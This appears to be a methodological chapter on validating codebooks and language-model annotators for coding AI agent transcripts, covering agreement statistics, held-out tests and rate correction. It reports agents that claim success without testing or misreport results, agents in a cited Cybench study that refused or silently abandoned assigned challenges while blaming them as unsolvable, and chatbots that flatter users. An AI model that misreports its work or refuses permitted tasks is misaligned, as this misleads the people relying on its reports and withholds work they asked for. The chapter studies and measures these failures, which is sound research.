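Two coders who apply 14 codes to five transcripts each make 70 yes-or-no decisions. Cemri and colleagues report accuracy, recall and precision for their LLM annotator, and these figures imply that people chose yes in about 16% of such decisions, or roughly two codes per transcript. At that rate, a κ of 0.88 means that two coders disagreed on about two of the 70 decisions. A third disagreement would have lowered κ to 0.84. The simple formula gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.72 to 1 for one pair in one round,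 and the true uncertainty is larger because decisions about the same transcript are not independent.

The rounds provide even less evidence about individual codes. A code that applies to 16% of transcripts has a 42% chance of being absent from a random sample of five. "Information withholding" made up less than 1% of the failures in the full dataset, so it probably occurs in fewer than 2% of transcripts. There is about a three-in-four chance that none of the 15 transcripts would contain a case of it, so the coders may never have had to apply some of the definitions.

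The codebook also changed during the study. The team's released human labels use 18, 17, 17 and 14 codes in successive rounds. If the last set comes from a later test on new systems, the agreement score of 0.88 applies to a version with at least 17 codes, not to the published version with 14. The coders had also spent hours discussing the definitions, so their score is only weak evidence that someone new to the codebook could apply it the same way.

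A much larger agreement study can identify a weak code. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), a paper on debugging multi-agent systems, three annotators independently labelled all 536 failures. Fleiss' kappa for these initial labels was 0.811 (95% confidence interval 0.759 to 0.857) for the type of step at which the failure lay, but only 0.374 for repeated or stalled progress, one of the four failure categories. That category also accounted for 86 of the 123 category labels that the team added in its final annotation, so the researchers wrote an explicit rule for it.

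### The LLM annotator and the unseen systems

Cemri and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 model to code 1,642 transcripts from seven systems. It received the whole transcript, the definitions and some examples from the human-labelled data. They tested it on human labels held out from the agreement rounds:

| Version | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without examples | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
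| With examples | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

An annotator that never reported a failure would have scored about 84%, so the 94% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. The model found just over three quarters of the human-labelled failures (its recall), and about five in six of its own labels matched a human one (its precision). The test set can't have had more than 21 transcripts, because the agreement studies, in which three experts labelled each transcript, covered only 21 in all.

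The paper also reports a κ of 0.79, which Section 3.4 attributes to people who applied the finished codebook to transcripts from OpenManus and Magentic-One, two systems that were not used to develop it. The introduction gives this score in the same sentence as the LLM annotator's 0.77, so readers could mistake it for the model's score on those systems. Because the transcripts were new, the 0.79 is better evidence for the codebook than the 0.88. The LLM annotator later coded 225 transcripts from the same two systems, but that coding has no published agreement score, and the 0.79 is not evidence that it was reliable.

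This test was probably also very small. If 15 of the 21 transcripts in the agreement studies came from the three earlier rounds, only six were left for this one, and the drop from 0.88 to 0.79 could easily be chance. Cemri and colleagues also report that the codebook needed no changes for the new systems. But even if it fully covered six transcripts, up to 39% of transcripts from those systems could still contain something it doesn't cover.

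### What others found when they used MAST

In *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of agents that can consult a stronger model, researchers had an automatic judge pick the main MAST failure in each failed transcript. They checked 40 of its choices by hand and agreed with 35 (87.5%). They mention MAST's 94% as a reference point, but the two figures measure different things. Most of the yes-or-no decisions behind the 94% were easy noes, whereas a judge that has to pick one failure out of 14 will rarely be right by luck. Agreement also varied between the four set-ups, from 7 out of 10 in one to 10 out of 10 in two. With so few cases this may be chance, but if the difference is real, the judge's errors would distort the comparison between set-ups.

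Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, matched the 65 failure types in their codebook to MAST's 14. They had collected failure episodes from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report bugs, and 63% of these episodes belonged to types with no MAST counterpart. Much of this gap arises because MAST describes how agents work together, while Li and colleagues also include single agents and outside problems such as an unavailable online service. Every MAST code had at least one counterpart in their codebook, and they acknowledge that MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination.

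Li and colleagues also inspected 50 random episodes individually and judged that MAST could not express 39 of them, whereas their matching of types had implied 33. The two methods agreed on 36 of the 50 episodes, a κ of only about 0.32. Whether a codebook covers an episode is a matter of judgement, so a coverage test needs a second coder too.

The LLM annotator's score is also unlikely to carry over to other codebooks. Pitre and colleagues asked several models to apply their taxonomy of communication failures directly to whole discussions, much as o1 did with MAST. The models sometimes recognised the broad categories but did badly on the detailed codes, especially when deciding whether a later reply had repaired an earlier mistake. Pitre and colleagues concluded that this approach was not reliable enough for their purpose.

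### What developers object to

The MAST transcripts come from benchmark tasks without a real user. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead covers 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects. It defines episodes of misalignment as breakdowns that become visible when the developer corrects the agent or objects, so an agent's false claim of success counts only if the developer noticed it and said so.

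GPT-5.4 read each session and wrote a short record of every episode, with quotations. In a second pass, it discarded records whose evidence did not support them, which reduced the total from 29,896 to 16,118. Two annotators checked 200 of the remaining records and judged 93% to be real cases.

Two researchers independently open-coded 100 random records and reconciled their notes into a codebook. After three rounds of revision, it had seven symptoms (such as "misread developer intent") plus a catch-all, and seven causes, including "cannot determine". Four more questions covered how severe the damage was, what it affected, whether the session showed the problem being resolved, and who resolved it. GPT-5.4 then coded all 16,118 records.

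To test the coding, two researchers independently labelled 100 randomly chosen records with the finished codebook, then reconciled their answers into gold labels. The sample was drawn from more than 16,000 records, so at most a few of the 100 could have been used to develop the codebook.

| Question | Agreement between the researchers | Model's accuracy against the gold labels |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom | 0.79 | 0.84 |
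| Cause | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Severity of damage | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| What the damage affected | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Whether resolved | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Who resolved it | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| **Average** | **0.78** | **0.82** |

Agreement was lowest on causes, as one would expect, but the scoring somewhat understated it. A record could have several causes, and only an exact match counted, so two researchers who agreed on one cause but differed on another were scored as disagreeing.

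The result for severity is more worrying because one of the study's main findings depends on it. The model labelled 90.5% of all episodes as ones where the developer lost only effort or trust. If it also gave that label to 90 of the 100 test records, the label can be correct for at most 74 of the 100, which are the 64 records whose severity the model got right plus the ten it labelled differently. So 90.5% is probably too high. The model did not necessarily understate the harm, because the other options included "no damage" and "unobservable" as well as two levels of system damage.

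Tang and colleagues report percent agreement because κ can be low when one code dominates, but readers cannot tell from it how much of the 0.71 agreement on severity is due to chance.

### A saturation claim based on provisional labels

After open-coding the first 100 records, Tang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 label all the records with the current codebook, then read ten records from each code, paying special attention to the catch-all codes. In the second round they clarified or renamed four codes. In the third they merged "inconsistent instruction", which applied to only 0.11% of records, into "underspecified instruction". They write that no further revisions were needed, "indicating saturation".

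Sampling by code lets the researchers see examples of rare codes that a random sample would probably miss. It is also a good way to find codes that overlap or lump different things together. But it is a weak way to find missing codes, because a behaviour that has no code will come up only if it is among the ten records drawn from whichever code the model put it under. Suppose that 5% of the records under the most common symptom, "developer constraint violation", or about 300 episodes, show something new. A random sample of ten would miss all of them 60% of the time.

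The model put only 0.34% of episodes in the catch-all category for symptoms, about 55 in total, which is few enough to read in full. The low share is weak evidence that the codebook covered all the symptoms, because the model may have applied existing codes to episodes that didn't fit them.

The reported revisions to the codebook became smaller, which is encouraging, but they had not stopped by the third round. The team could have tested its claim by open-coding another 100 random records with the model's labels hidden and counting how many needed a new code.

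### Agreement with a person and agreement with a model

Li and colleagues first open-coded 397 failures described in research papers, then applied the resulting codebook to 1,196 failure episodes from GitHub. When several episodes shared a mechanism that no code described, they added a code and went back over the earlier records. They stopped when they found no more recurring mechanisms that lacked a code. They also labeled each episode by what was responsible for the failure, the stage of the work and the capability involved.

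In a pilot, κ was only about 0.3 to 0.4. The team then clarified the boundaries between codes and froze its protocol. After that, one person and the model DeepSeek-V3.1 each coded all the data. Their agreement on the type of failure was κ = 0.72 for the research papers and 0.81 for GitHub.

Li and colleagues call these figures human–LLM agreement and treat them as secondary evidence. They had a second person, trained on separate material, code 150 GitHub episodes and 80 records from papers without seeing the earlier labels or the model's output.

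| Type of failure | Person and model (κ) | Two people (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| GitHub | 0.81 | 0.65 |

On GitHub, the person and the model agreed much more closely than the two people did. The samples differ, so part of the gap may be chance. The team had also used keyword searches and language model suggestions to propose candidate labels. If the first person saw these, the labels may have moved that person's choices closer to the model's. If the team had published only the 0.81, readers would have overestimated how well someone else could apply the codebook.

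Li and colleagues also ran a held-out test of their codebook's coverage. With the codebook frozen, they repeated their literature search for July 2025 to September 2026 and coded 69 failure records from 12 further studies. The design is sound, but the sample limits what the test can show. Even if the codebook covered every record, the 95% upper limit on the share of failures it misses would be about 4% if all 69 records were independent, and 22% if the records within each study were all alike. The test also covers only research papers, although three quarters of the original episodes came from GitHub.

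### Growing data and a large "other" pile

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a growing dataset of almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions. LLM annotators rate each session's success, assign the user a persona such as "vague requester", and classify the purpose of each prompt and any pushback against the agent. Tang and colleagues drew 5,785 of their sessions from an earlier release of *SWE-chat*.

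The team wrote a codebook for each task and measured agreement between people, which the main text describes as moderate to high. It then tested several models and prompt wordings against human gold labels and used the best combination for the full dataset. Two people also rated the success of 100 sessions, and their average rating was at least 50 out of 100 in 88 of them. The model rated 87.5% of all sessions at least 50. These totals are close, but they don't show that people and the model would give low ratings to the same sessions.

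The largest category of prompts is "other", at 31.5%, compared with 18.2% for requests to understand existing code. This could mean that the codebook lacks some common purposes. It could also result from the coding unit, because the annotator saw each prompt without the surrounding conversation, and a prompt like "yes, do that" is impossible to classify on its own. Reading a sample of these prompts in context would show whether the team needs more codes or more context. An "other" category this large makes the analysis less informative, but reporting its size lets readers see how much the codes leave unexplained.

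Because the dataset keeps growing, an annotator that did well on early sessions may do worse on later ones, which come from other users and newer agents. The team would need new gold labels from time to time to detect a decline.

### Why agents trust their own wrong code

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) examined agents that submit incorrect code after it has passed their own checks, a problem close to the running example. The tasks involved finite element analysis, a method for calculating how structures bend, stretch or vibrate. In 249 transcripts, the agent finished its work but the code failed the benchmark's comparison with a reference solution.

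In one study, researchers developed six codes through manual review and pilot judging, and used Fleiss' kappa to decide when to stop refining them. LLM judges then applied the codes to transcripts. The agent's tests covered too little in 73.1% of the transcripts. In 70.3% the agent relied on generic consistency checks, and in 28.5% its tests contained the same error as its code.

A kappa threshold is a sensible rule for deciding when definitions are clear enough, but not for deciding when the list of codes is complete. The study does have an advantage over most others, because the reference solutions had already shown that the program code was wrong and the judges only had to work out how the agent's checks had missed the error.

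All 249 transcripts are from failed runs, so the percentages alone don't show that poor testing caused the failures. Agents that got the right answer may have tested just as poorly. Cemri and colleagues compared successful and failed runs of two systems and found that inadequate verification was frequent in the successful runs too.

Both teams also tried to fix the problems they had found. Hamdi and colleagues assigned programming and testing to separate agents, and estimated an 88.8% chance that all three attempts at a task would succeed, compared with at most 78.8% for the combinations in their main comparison. Cemri and colleagues changed ChatDev so that it could finish only after one agent had confirmed that the program satisfied every review. It then solved 13 of 32 tasks (40.6%), up from 8 (25.0%). These improvements suggest that the codes identify real weaknesses, although extra checking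 might have helped even if many of the labels had been wrong.

### The five studies compared

| Study | Sample | Coders | Independence | Measure | Saturation evidence | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | 150 transcripts for the codebook; 1,642 coded by a model | Six experts for the codebook; three for agreement | Separate labels, five transcripts a round | Cohen's κ: 0.88 for people, 0.77 for the model | Statement that new insights had stopped | People on two new systems, κ = 0.79 |
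| Tang and colleagues | 100 records open-coded; 16,118 coded by a model | Two researchers | Separate labels on 100 records | Percent agreement 0.78; model accuracy 0.82 | Fewer revisions in each round, on records sampled by model label | Fresh random sample for agreement |
| Baumann and colleagues | Almost 18,000 sessions | Human experts for gold labels; LLM annotators | Two people rated 100 sessions | Agreement "moderate to high" | 31.5% of prompts under "other" | Models compared on gold labels |
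| Li and colleagues | 397 records from papers; 1,196 GitHub episodes | Two people and a model | Second person saw no earlier labels | Cohen's κ: 0.61–0.79 for people, 0.72–0.81 with the model | No recurring mechanisms left without a code | 69 records from 12 later studies |
| Hamdi and colleagues | 249 failed transcripts | Researchers for the codebook; LLM judges | Several ratings per case, as Fleiss' kappa requires | Fleiss' kappa | Kappa used as the stopping rule | Reference solutions checked the agents' code |

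Researchers now commonly revise the codebook in rounds, measure agreement, and use a language model for most or all of the coding. Cemri et al., Tang et al. and Baumann et al. each compared the model's labels with human gold labels before relying on its output, or published the comparison with that output.

The studies give much less evidence that their codebooks are complete. Three teams say their codebooks needed no further revision, but only Tang and colleagues describe what changed in each round, and none gives the number of new codes per batch. Two teams applied the finished codebook to data from a new source or period, but Cemri and colleagues mainly measured agreement on the new data, while Li and colleagues mainly measured coverage. Li and colleagues were also unusual in testing the codebook with a person who had not seen any of the earlier labels. *Repair or Resample?* reports per-category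 kappas and confidence intervals, which would have been useful in all five studies.

Readers could not compare the rates directly even with better agreement figures. The code "claims success without testing" would probably fall under "no or incomplete verification" in MAST, which made up 8.2% of all failures. Tang and colleagues would count it only if the developer objected, as "inaccurate self-reporting", which they found in 22.6% of episodes. The nearest code in Hamdi and colleagues' study is inadequate test coverage, which they found in 73.1% of failed transcripts. The rates differ so much partly because the first is a share of failures, the second a share of developers' complaints, and the third a share of transcripts already known to end in wrong code.

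## How is a language model tested before it codes at scale?

Suppose the team in the running example has 5,000 new transcripts, far more than two people can read, and wants a language model to apply "claims success without testing" to all of them. The team first has to turn the codebook entry into a prompt, then check whether the model's labels are good enough to use.

### From codebook entry to prompt

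Most of the entry can go into the prompt unchanged. The additions in this table follow the advice in Dubois and colleagues' seven-step guide to analysing transcripts.

| Part of the prompt | "Claims success without testing" |
|---|---|
| Task | Grade the finished transcript between the two marked lines. Do not continue the agent's work. |
| Definition | In its final report the agent states, without a hedge, that the bug is fixed or the code works, and it did not run the project's code after its last change to how that code behaves. "Should" alone is not a hedge. |
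| Applies | The agent ran only a style checker and called the fix verified. The agent passed its tests, rewrote a loop and did not test again. |
| Does not apply | The agent said that it could not test. The agent ran a failing test and reported success (use "misreports test result"). |
| Other answers | "Cannot tell" if the transcript lacks the necessary output. "Other", with a description, if the report misleads in a way that no code covers. |
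| Form of the answer | Quote the claim, the last change to the code and the last command that ran it, with message numbers. Explain the decision. Then give the label. |

The first row prevents an occasional failure in which the model continues the task in the transcript instead of grading it, or refuses to assess it.

Human coders can draw on decisions they made in meetings, such as what "should" means, but a model has only the prompt. Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend putting every rule about what counts as a case into the definitions and examples, so people and the model work from the same text. They recommend using the surrounding instructions only for procedure.

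Models also sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript. Asking for quotations reduces this, and a simple program can check that each quoted passage exists. But part of the evidence for this code is that a test was not run, which can't be quoted, so the prompt requires the last change and the last run to let a person check their order.

Asking a model to explain its reasoning before it gives a label makes mistakes easier to diagnose, but it doesn't reliably make the label more accurate. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered performance in 45% of cases. Including four labelled examples helped nearly every model they tried. A team can test its prompt with and without the explanation and the examples.

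### A scanner for refusals

Dubois and colleagues illustrate their guide with Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. They had agents attempt each challenge ten times, and the scores were lower than they expected. When they read some of the failed attempts, they found that agents had declined key steps as too dangerous or stopped halfway.

The researchers first searched the transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". This found a few refusals but missed many others, because models refuse in different words. They then wrote a prompt with four codes: no refusal, partial refusal (the agent objects but makes real progress), indirect refusal (it avoids the task without saying so) and critical refusal (it never attempts the task). They gave the coding model whole transcripts, since an agent may refuse at first and comply later. They tried the prompt on ten transcripts, then ten more.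 The coding model sometimes continued the hacking challenge instead of coding the transcript, so they clarified the instructions.

A researcher labelled a validation set of 400 transcripts, and the team compared these labels with the model's. The model's F₁ score for distinguishing refusals from non-refusals was 0.998, and 99.0% of its four-way labels matched the researcher's. While reviewing the results, the team noticed that some agents gave up and blamed an unsolvable challenge or a faulty test environment. The team then expanded the definition of indirect refusal to include claiming that a challenge was unsolvable, and reran the scanner on the validation set.

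These scores are very high, but they measure only the model's agreement with one person, who was also one of the researchers. Dubois and colleagues justify using a single labeller because refusal is fairly objective. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, a short summary of the guide, likewise accepts one annotator for questions such as whether code is valid, but suggests several for questions such as whether an answer is harmful. It is also unclear which model the scores are for, because Dubois and colleagues name GPT-5 as the scanner but report results for Sonnet 4.

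The revised definition may have made the code less objective. An agent that tries hard, fails and wrongly concludes that the challenge has no solution could now count as refusing. This matters because the researchers wanted to know whether low scores reflected a lack of ability or a lack of cooperation.

### Separate transcripts for tuning and testing

The second run cannot show how well the revised prompt would do on new transcripts, because the researchers revised it after studying the same 400. Accuracy had been 99.0%, or about four wrong labels, so there was also little to improve.

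The risk grows with the number of prompts a team tries. Suppose it writes 20 prompts that would each label 85% of all transcripts correctly, and tests them on 100 labelled transcripts. If their errors are unrelated, the best prompt will score about 91% by luck. Real prompts share many errors, so the gain is usually smaller, but the best score will still tend to be too high.

The team should divide its labelled transcripts into a development set, which it can use to revise the prompt as often as it likes, and a test set, which it uses once, after freezing the prompt. Examples in the prompt must come from the development set. If the team changes the prompt after a poor test result, it needs new test transcripts, as it would after revising the codebook. The people who label the test set should not see the coding model's labels.

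### Transcripts the model did not flag

A random test set may contain very few cases of a rare code. Dubois and colleagues suggest stratifying the test set by the model's labels, the outcome of the task and the model's uncertainty. They stress that a team whose scanner reports only positive cases must also read transcripts the scanner did not flag.

Suppose the model flags 1,200 of the 5,000 transcripts. The team draws 100 of these and 100 of the other 3,800, mixes them and has people label them. The code applies to 90 of the flagged transcripts and to 8 of the unflagged ones. Scaling each group up to its real size gives:

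| | Gold label: yes | Gold label: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model: yes** | 1,080 | 120 | 1,200 |
| **Model: no** | 304 | 3,496 | 3,800 |
| **Total** | 1,384 | 3,616 | 5,000 |

Precision, the share of the model's yes labels that are correct, is 1,080 / 1,200 = 0.90. Recall, the share of real cases that the model found, is 1,080 / 1,384 = 0.78. If the team had read only flagged transcripts, it could have calculated the precision but not the recall.

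Without scaling, the test would overstate the model's recall. The model found 90 of the 98 real cases in the 200 test transcripts, a recall of 0.92, but the sample contains far too few unflagged transcripts, where all the missed cases are. Scaling also lowers Cohen's κ between the model and the gold labels from 0.82 to 0.78.

Recall is also the least certain of these figures. It depends on the eight missed cases found in 100 unflagged transcripts, and the 95% confidence interval for that 8% share runs from about 3.5% to 15%. Recall could therefore be between 0.65 and 0.89, even if the precision is exactly right. Reading more unflagged transcripts would narrow this range most.

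For very rare behaviour, even 100 unflagged transcripts may contain no missed cases. Dubois and colleagues suggest first running a broader scanner, then having people read what it flags. For example, a team looking for agents that searched for the answer could use a scanner that flags any use of the internet.

### Why correlation is not enough

Researchers who use a model to give scores often report how well its scores correlate with human scores. But a model that is always harsher than people can still give scores that correlate perfectly with theirs, and a team counting the transcripts above a cut-off would then get the wrong number.

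In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) tested 54 models as judges of whether an answer matched a reference answer fully, partly or not at all. Three experts had rated each of the 1,994 answers. Of the 54 models, 36 reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average rating. They then compared each model's average κ with the experts to the experts' average κ with one another, which was 0.801. Only 27 models came within one standard deviation of the human level or exceeded it. GPT-4o did not pass this second test because its κ was 0.728, although its correlation was 0.818.

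This supports using a stricter test, but it is weaker evidence that κ selects different models than correlation does. All 27 models that passed had correlations of at least 0.826, and the nine that failed the second step had correlations of 0.823 or less, so a correlation cut-off of 0.825 would have selected the same models. But nobody could have known to use that cut-off without calculating κ, and in other data a model could be consistently too harsh, which can lower κ without lowering the correlation.

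### Human agreement as the comparison

A κ of 0.70 between a model and a person is disappointing if two people reach 0.90, but about the most a team can expect if they reach 0.72. The comparison requires at least two independent human labels for each test transcript, as well as the gold label.

The test also has to compare the model's agreement with each human coder to the human coders' agreement with each other. Suppose two people each apply a yes-or-no code correctly to 90% of transcripts, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on 82% of transcripts. A model that is right 85% of the time matches 85% of the gold labels, which looks better than 82% even though the model is less accurate than either person. If its errors are also unrelated to theirs, it agrees with each person on only 78% of transcripts.

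By the same arithmetic, a model that was always right would agree with each person on 90% of transcripts, so agreement above the human level can be a good sign. Four of the models in *Judge's Verdict* exceeded the human level, but Han and colleagues could not tell whether these models were more reliable than the experts or overlooked subtleties on which experts reasonably differ.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. The benchmark measures how often chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, for instance by flattering users or pretending to have a human life. Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether each response broke a given rule, and six people also labelled 90 responses, two people to each. Average agreement was κ = 0.71 between the model and a person and 0.76 between two people. With only 90 responses, the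 95% interval for the human figure runs from about 0.62 to 0.90, so the model might be slightly better or clearly worse than a typical person.

A second study used 180 new responses, 20 for each of nine rules. Overall, κ was 0.65 between the model and people, and 0.73 between people. The gap was much larger for flattery (0.44 and 0.76). For artificially human speech, such as deliberate hesitations, the model agreed with people more than people agreed with each other (0.65 and 0.47). Twenty responses per rule give only rough estimates, but an overall κ of 0.71 would not have shown the low agreement on flattery.

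Low agreement may come from the codebook or from the model. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) separates errors caused by ambiguity in the task from errors specific to the model, and uses a small round of human labelling to estimate the ambiguity. A better prompt or model can reduce the model-specific errors. If people also disagree about the same transcripts, the team should look at the codebook definition first.

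### A new model needs a new test

Test results apply only to the model and prompt tested. Huang and colleagues refined their rules until Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts matched their own reading, then gave the same prompts to GPT-5.4. In the second study, GPT-5.4's agreement with people was only κ = 0.44. It flagged tactics for prolonging the conversation in 79.3% of responses, compared with 49.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. The two models evidently applied the same wording differently.

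The ranking of the chatbots hardly changed between judges, with a rank correlation of at least 0.96 between any two of the three tested. A team that only wants to know which agent is worst may therefore be able to switch models, but a team that publishes rates cannot mix labels from two judges. Dubois and colleagues advise validating the whole set-up again whenever the model changes. An update to the same product can also change its labels, so the team should record the exact version and keep its test set. It can then test the next version without new human labels, provided that it has not used those transcripts to tune the prompt.

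### The alternative annotator test

None of these measures establishes how close to human agreement is close enough. Calderon and colleagues proposed a statistical test that gives a yes-or-no answer. It compares the model with each human coder by checking which of the two better matches the remaining coders.

1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 randomly drawn transcripts, and the model labels them too.
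2. The team leaves out coder A. For each transcript, it calculates the share of the remaining coders whose label A matched, and the share whose label the model matched.
3. It counts how often the model did at least as well as A, and how often A did at least as well as the model. Ties count for both. The two resulting shares are called advantage probabilities.
4. It subtracts an allowance, ε, from A's share, because human labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues used 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. A paired t-test then shows whether the model's share is significantly higher than A's reduced share. If so, the model wins against A.
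5. The team repeats this for every coder and corrects the results for having run several tests.
6. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the coders.

Suppose the model and A tie on 80 of 100 transcripts, the model does better on 8 and A does better on 12. The model's advantage probability is then 0.88 and A's is 0.92. The model wins easily with ε = 0.2 (t = −3.6) but doesn't win with ε = 0.1 (t = −1.3). Because the choice of ε can decide the outcome, the team should set it before seeing any labels.

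Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Results also differed within datasets. All the models that could read images of skin lesions passed on colour features but struggled with shape features. A team should therefore run the test separately for each code.

The basic version of the test is unsuitable for rare codes. If a behaviour occurs in 2% of transcripts, a model that always marks it absent will tie with each coder on nearly all transcripts and will pass. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for unbalanced labels.

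### A test for coders who labelled different transcripts

Many projects don't have three people who all labelled the same transcripts. Crowd workers may each label only a few items, and some datasets don't record who gave which label. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version of the test that needs at least three human labels per item but allows different people to label different items.

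The team draws a random sample of its transcripts, with replacement, and picks three human labels for each. It calculates Krippendorff's α for these labels, replaces one label per transcript with the model's, and calculates α again. By default, the second α can be lower than the first by up to 10% of the human disagreement, which is 1 minus the first α. If the first α is 0.70, the disagreement is 0.30, so the second α can be as low as 0.67. The team repeats the procedure several hundred times, and the model passes if the drop stays within the limit in more than 95% of the repetitions.

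Omar and colleagues ran the test on 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 model–dataset pairs (35.3%) and raised agreement in 49 of these. Every model passed on a set of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where people agreed almost perfectly (α = 0.90). About 100 items were often enough for the test.

The number of passes rises to 95 if each model uses its best prompt. But Omar and colleagues chose that prompt based on its results on the same items, so some of the extra passes are probably due to luck.

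One image dataset came with independent correct answers, so the test could be checked directly. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test can identify accurate annotators, although a cat or a lorry in a picture is much easier to define than most behaviour in a transcript.

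### What a pass means when people agree poorly

Both tests compare a model with the available coders. If those coders rarely agree with each other, a model can match them and still produce useless labels.

*ALTRA-TEST* permits a larger loss in α when human agreement is lower. If the human α is 0.05, the permitted loss is 0.095, so a model could pass even with a mixed α below zero. Omar and colleagues found that a model giving random labels never passed when the human α was above 0.1, but began to pass below that. They advise against using the test unless the human α is at least 0.2, which is still far below Krippendorff's lower limit of 0.667.

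Calderon and colleagues expect the opposite problem with their test. When the remaining coders contradict each other, it is harder to tell whether the model or the excluded coder matches them better, so the model is less likely to pass. They consider this useful because a failure can alert the team to unclear instructions. But if ε is large, the model can pass anyway. Suppose three coders and a model all answer a yes-or-no question about 100 transcripts by tossing coins. The model and the excluded coder will tie on about three quarters of the transcripts, and each is equally likely to match better on the rest. With ε = 0.2, the model will nearly always pass.

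A pass under such conditions means that replacing a person with the model would make little difference. It doesn't show that either can recognise the behaviour. The team should improve the codebook until people agree, and only then test the model.

### Broad codes and detailed codes

A model may apply broad codes well but fail on detailed ones. Pitre and colleagues found this when they had models code whole debates between AI agents directly. The code "Claims success without testing" could cause similar trouble, because the claim, the last edit and the last test may be far apart in the transcript.

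Pitre and colleagues got better results by splitting the coding into steps. A model first summarised each failed debate on a card that listed the errors in each round and the supporting evidence. Later steps matched these errors to codes. Against reconciled human labels, this procedure reached an F₁ of 0.91 for the six broad categories and 0.84 for the detailed codes, pooled over all codes.

The broad score is less impressive than it looks, because an annotator that ignored the text and always ticked the same five categories would score about 0.77 if the test debates resembled the full dataset. Pooled scores can also hide poor results on rare codes. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that models agreed with people notably better on common types of error than on rare ones, where agreement between models and people fell further below agreement between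 people.

A team can also check a model by running it twice on the same transcripts, which takes little extra effort. In a later part of the debate study, two runs with nearly identical definitions agreed in 81.2% of debates on whether the agents had settled on an answer too early (κ = 0.62). If a model's labels vary this much between runs, the team cannot expect them to match gold labels consistently. The team could let the model assign the broad code and have people choose the detailed one, at least until a better prompt or model passes the test for that detailed code.

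## How do a language model's coding errors change the findings?

A language model can do well in validation and still report the wrong rate. Suppose one codes 5,000 transcripts with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of transcripts without the behaviour that the model labels no. If θ is the true rate, the model will on average report

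p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

| True rate | Reported rate | Share of yes labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.5% | 25% |
| 5% | 8.8% | 46% |
| 20% | 20% | 80% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 94% |

Suppose a model codes 5,000 transcripts, finding 80% of the real cases and wrongly flagging 5% of the other transcripts. If the true rate is 20%, the model misses 200 of the 1,000 real cases and wrongly flags 200 other transcripts, so the total is correct. If the true rate is 2%, it finds 80 of the 100 real cases but wrongly flags 245 other transcripts, so it reports a rate of 6.5%, more than three times the true rate. Accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, because it is higher for the rare code (94.7%) than for the common one (92%).

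The errors also make real changes look smaller. If a new version of the agent cut the true rate from 20% to 2%, the reported rate would fall by 13.5 percentage points instead of 18.

### Working back to the true rate

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a correction for medical screening tests, which have the same problem. They solved the formula for θ:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

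For a reported rate of 6.5%, the corrected rate is 0.015 / 0.75, or 2%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction to language models and adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the reported rate, the sensitivity and the specificity.

The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect annotator and 0 for one that guesses. The correction divides any error in p by J, so a one-point error becomes 1.3 points when J is 0.75 and ten points when J is 0.1.

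For a rare code, the correction is unstable even when J is high, because it depends heavily on the specificity. If the specificity were 0.96 instead of 0.95, the same reported 6.5% would mean a true rate of 3.3%. At 0.94 it would mean 0.7%, and at 0.93 the corrected rate would be negative. To measure the specificity to within one percentage point, people would have to label about 1,800 transcripts that don't contain the behaviour.

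*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a model's judgements of whether 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. The estimated specificity of 0.968 came from 94 human-labelled pairs, three of which the model had got wrong. When the model judged fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar, the researchers set the corrected rate to zero. False alarms alone could explain a rate that low, so a corrected rate of zero does not show that there were no similar pairs.

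A team with human labels could also ignore the model and report the human rate. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two models gave the better answer. None of the seven judges they tested gave a corrected estimate more precise than the one from the same number of human labels alone. One judge did so on an easier benchmark. By their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs more than about 0.85 on both before it can improve precision. For the 2% code above, the corrected estimate would have more than twice the standard error of the estimate from human labels alone.

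### Adding the average difference

Another correction does not need the sensitivity or specificity. People label a random subset of the transcripts, and the team calculates

estimated rate = (model's rate on all transcripts) + (average of human label minus model label on the subset)

with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. Survey statisticians have long used this as the difference estimator. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended the idea to medians, regressions and other statistics.

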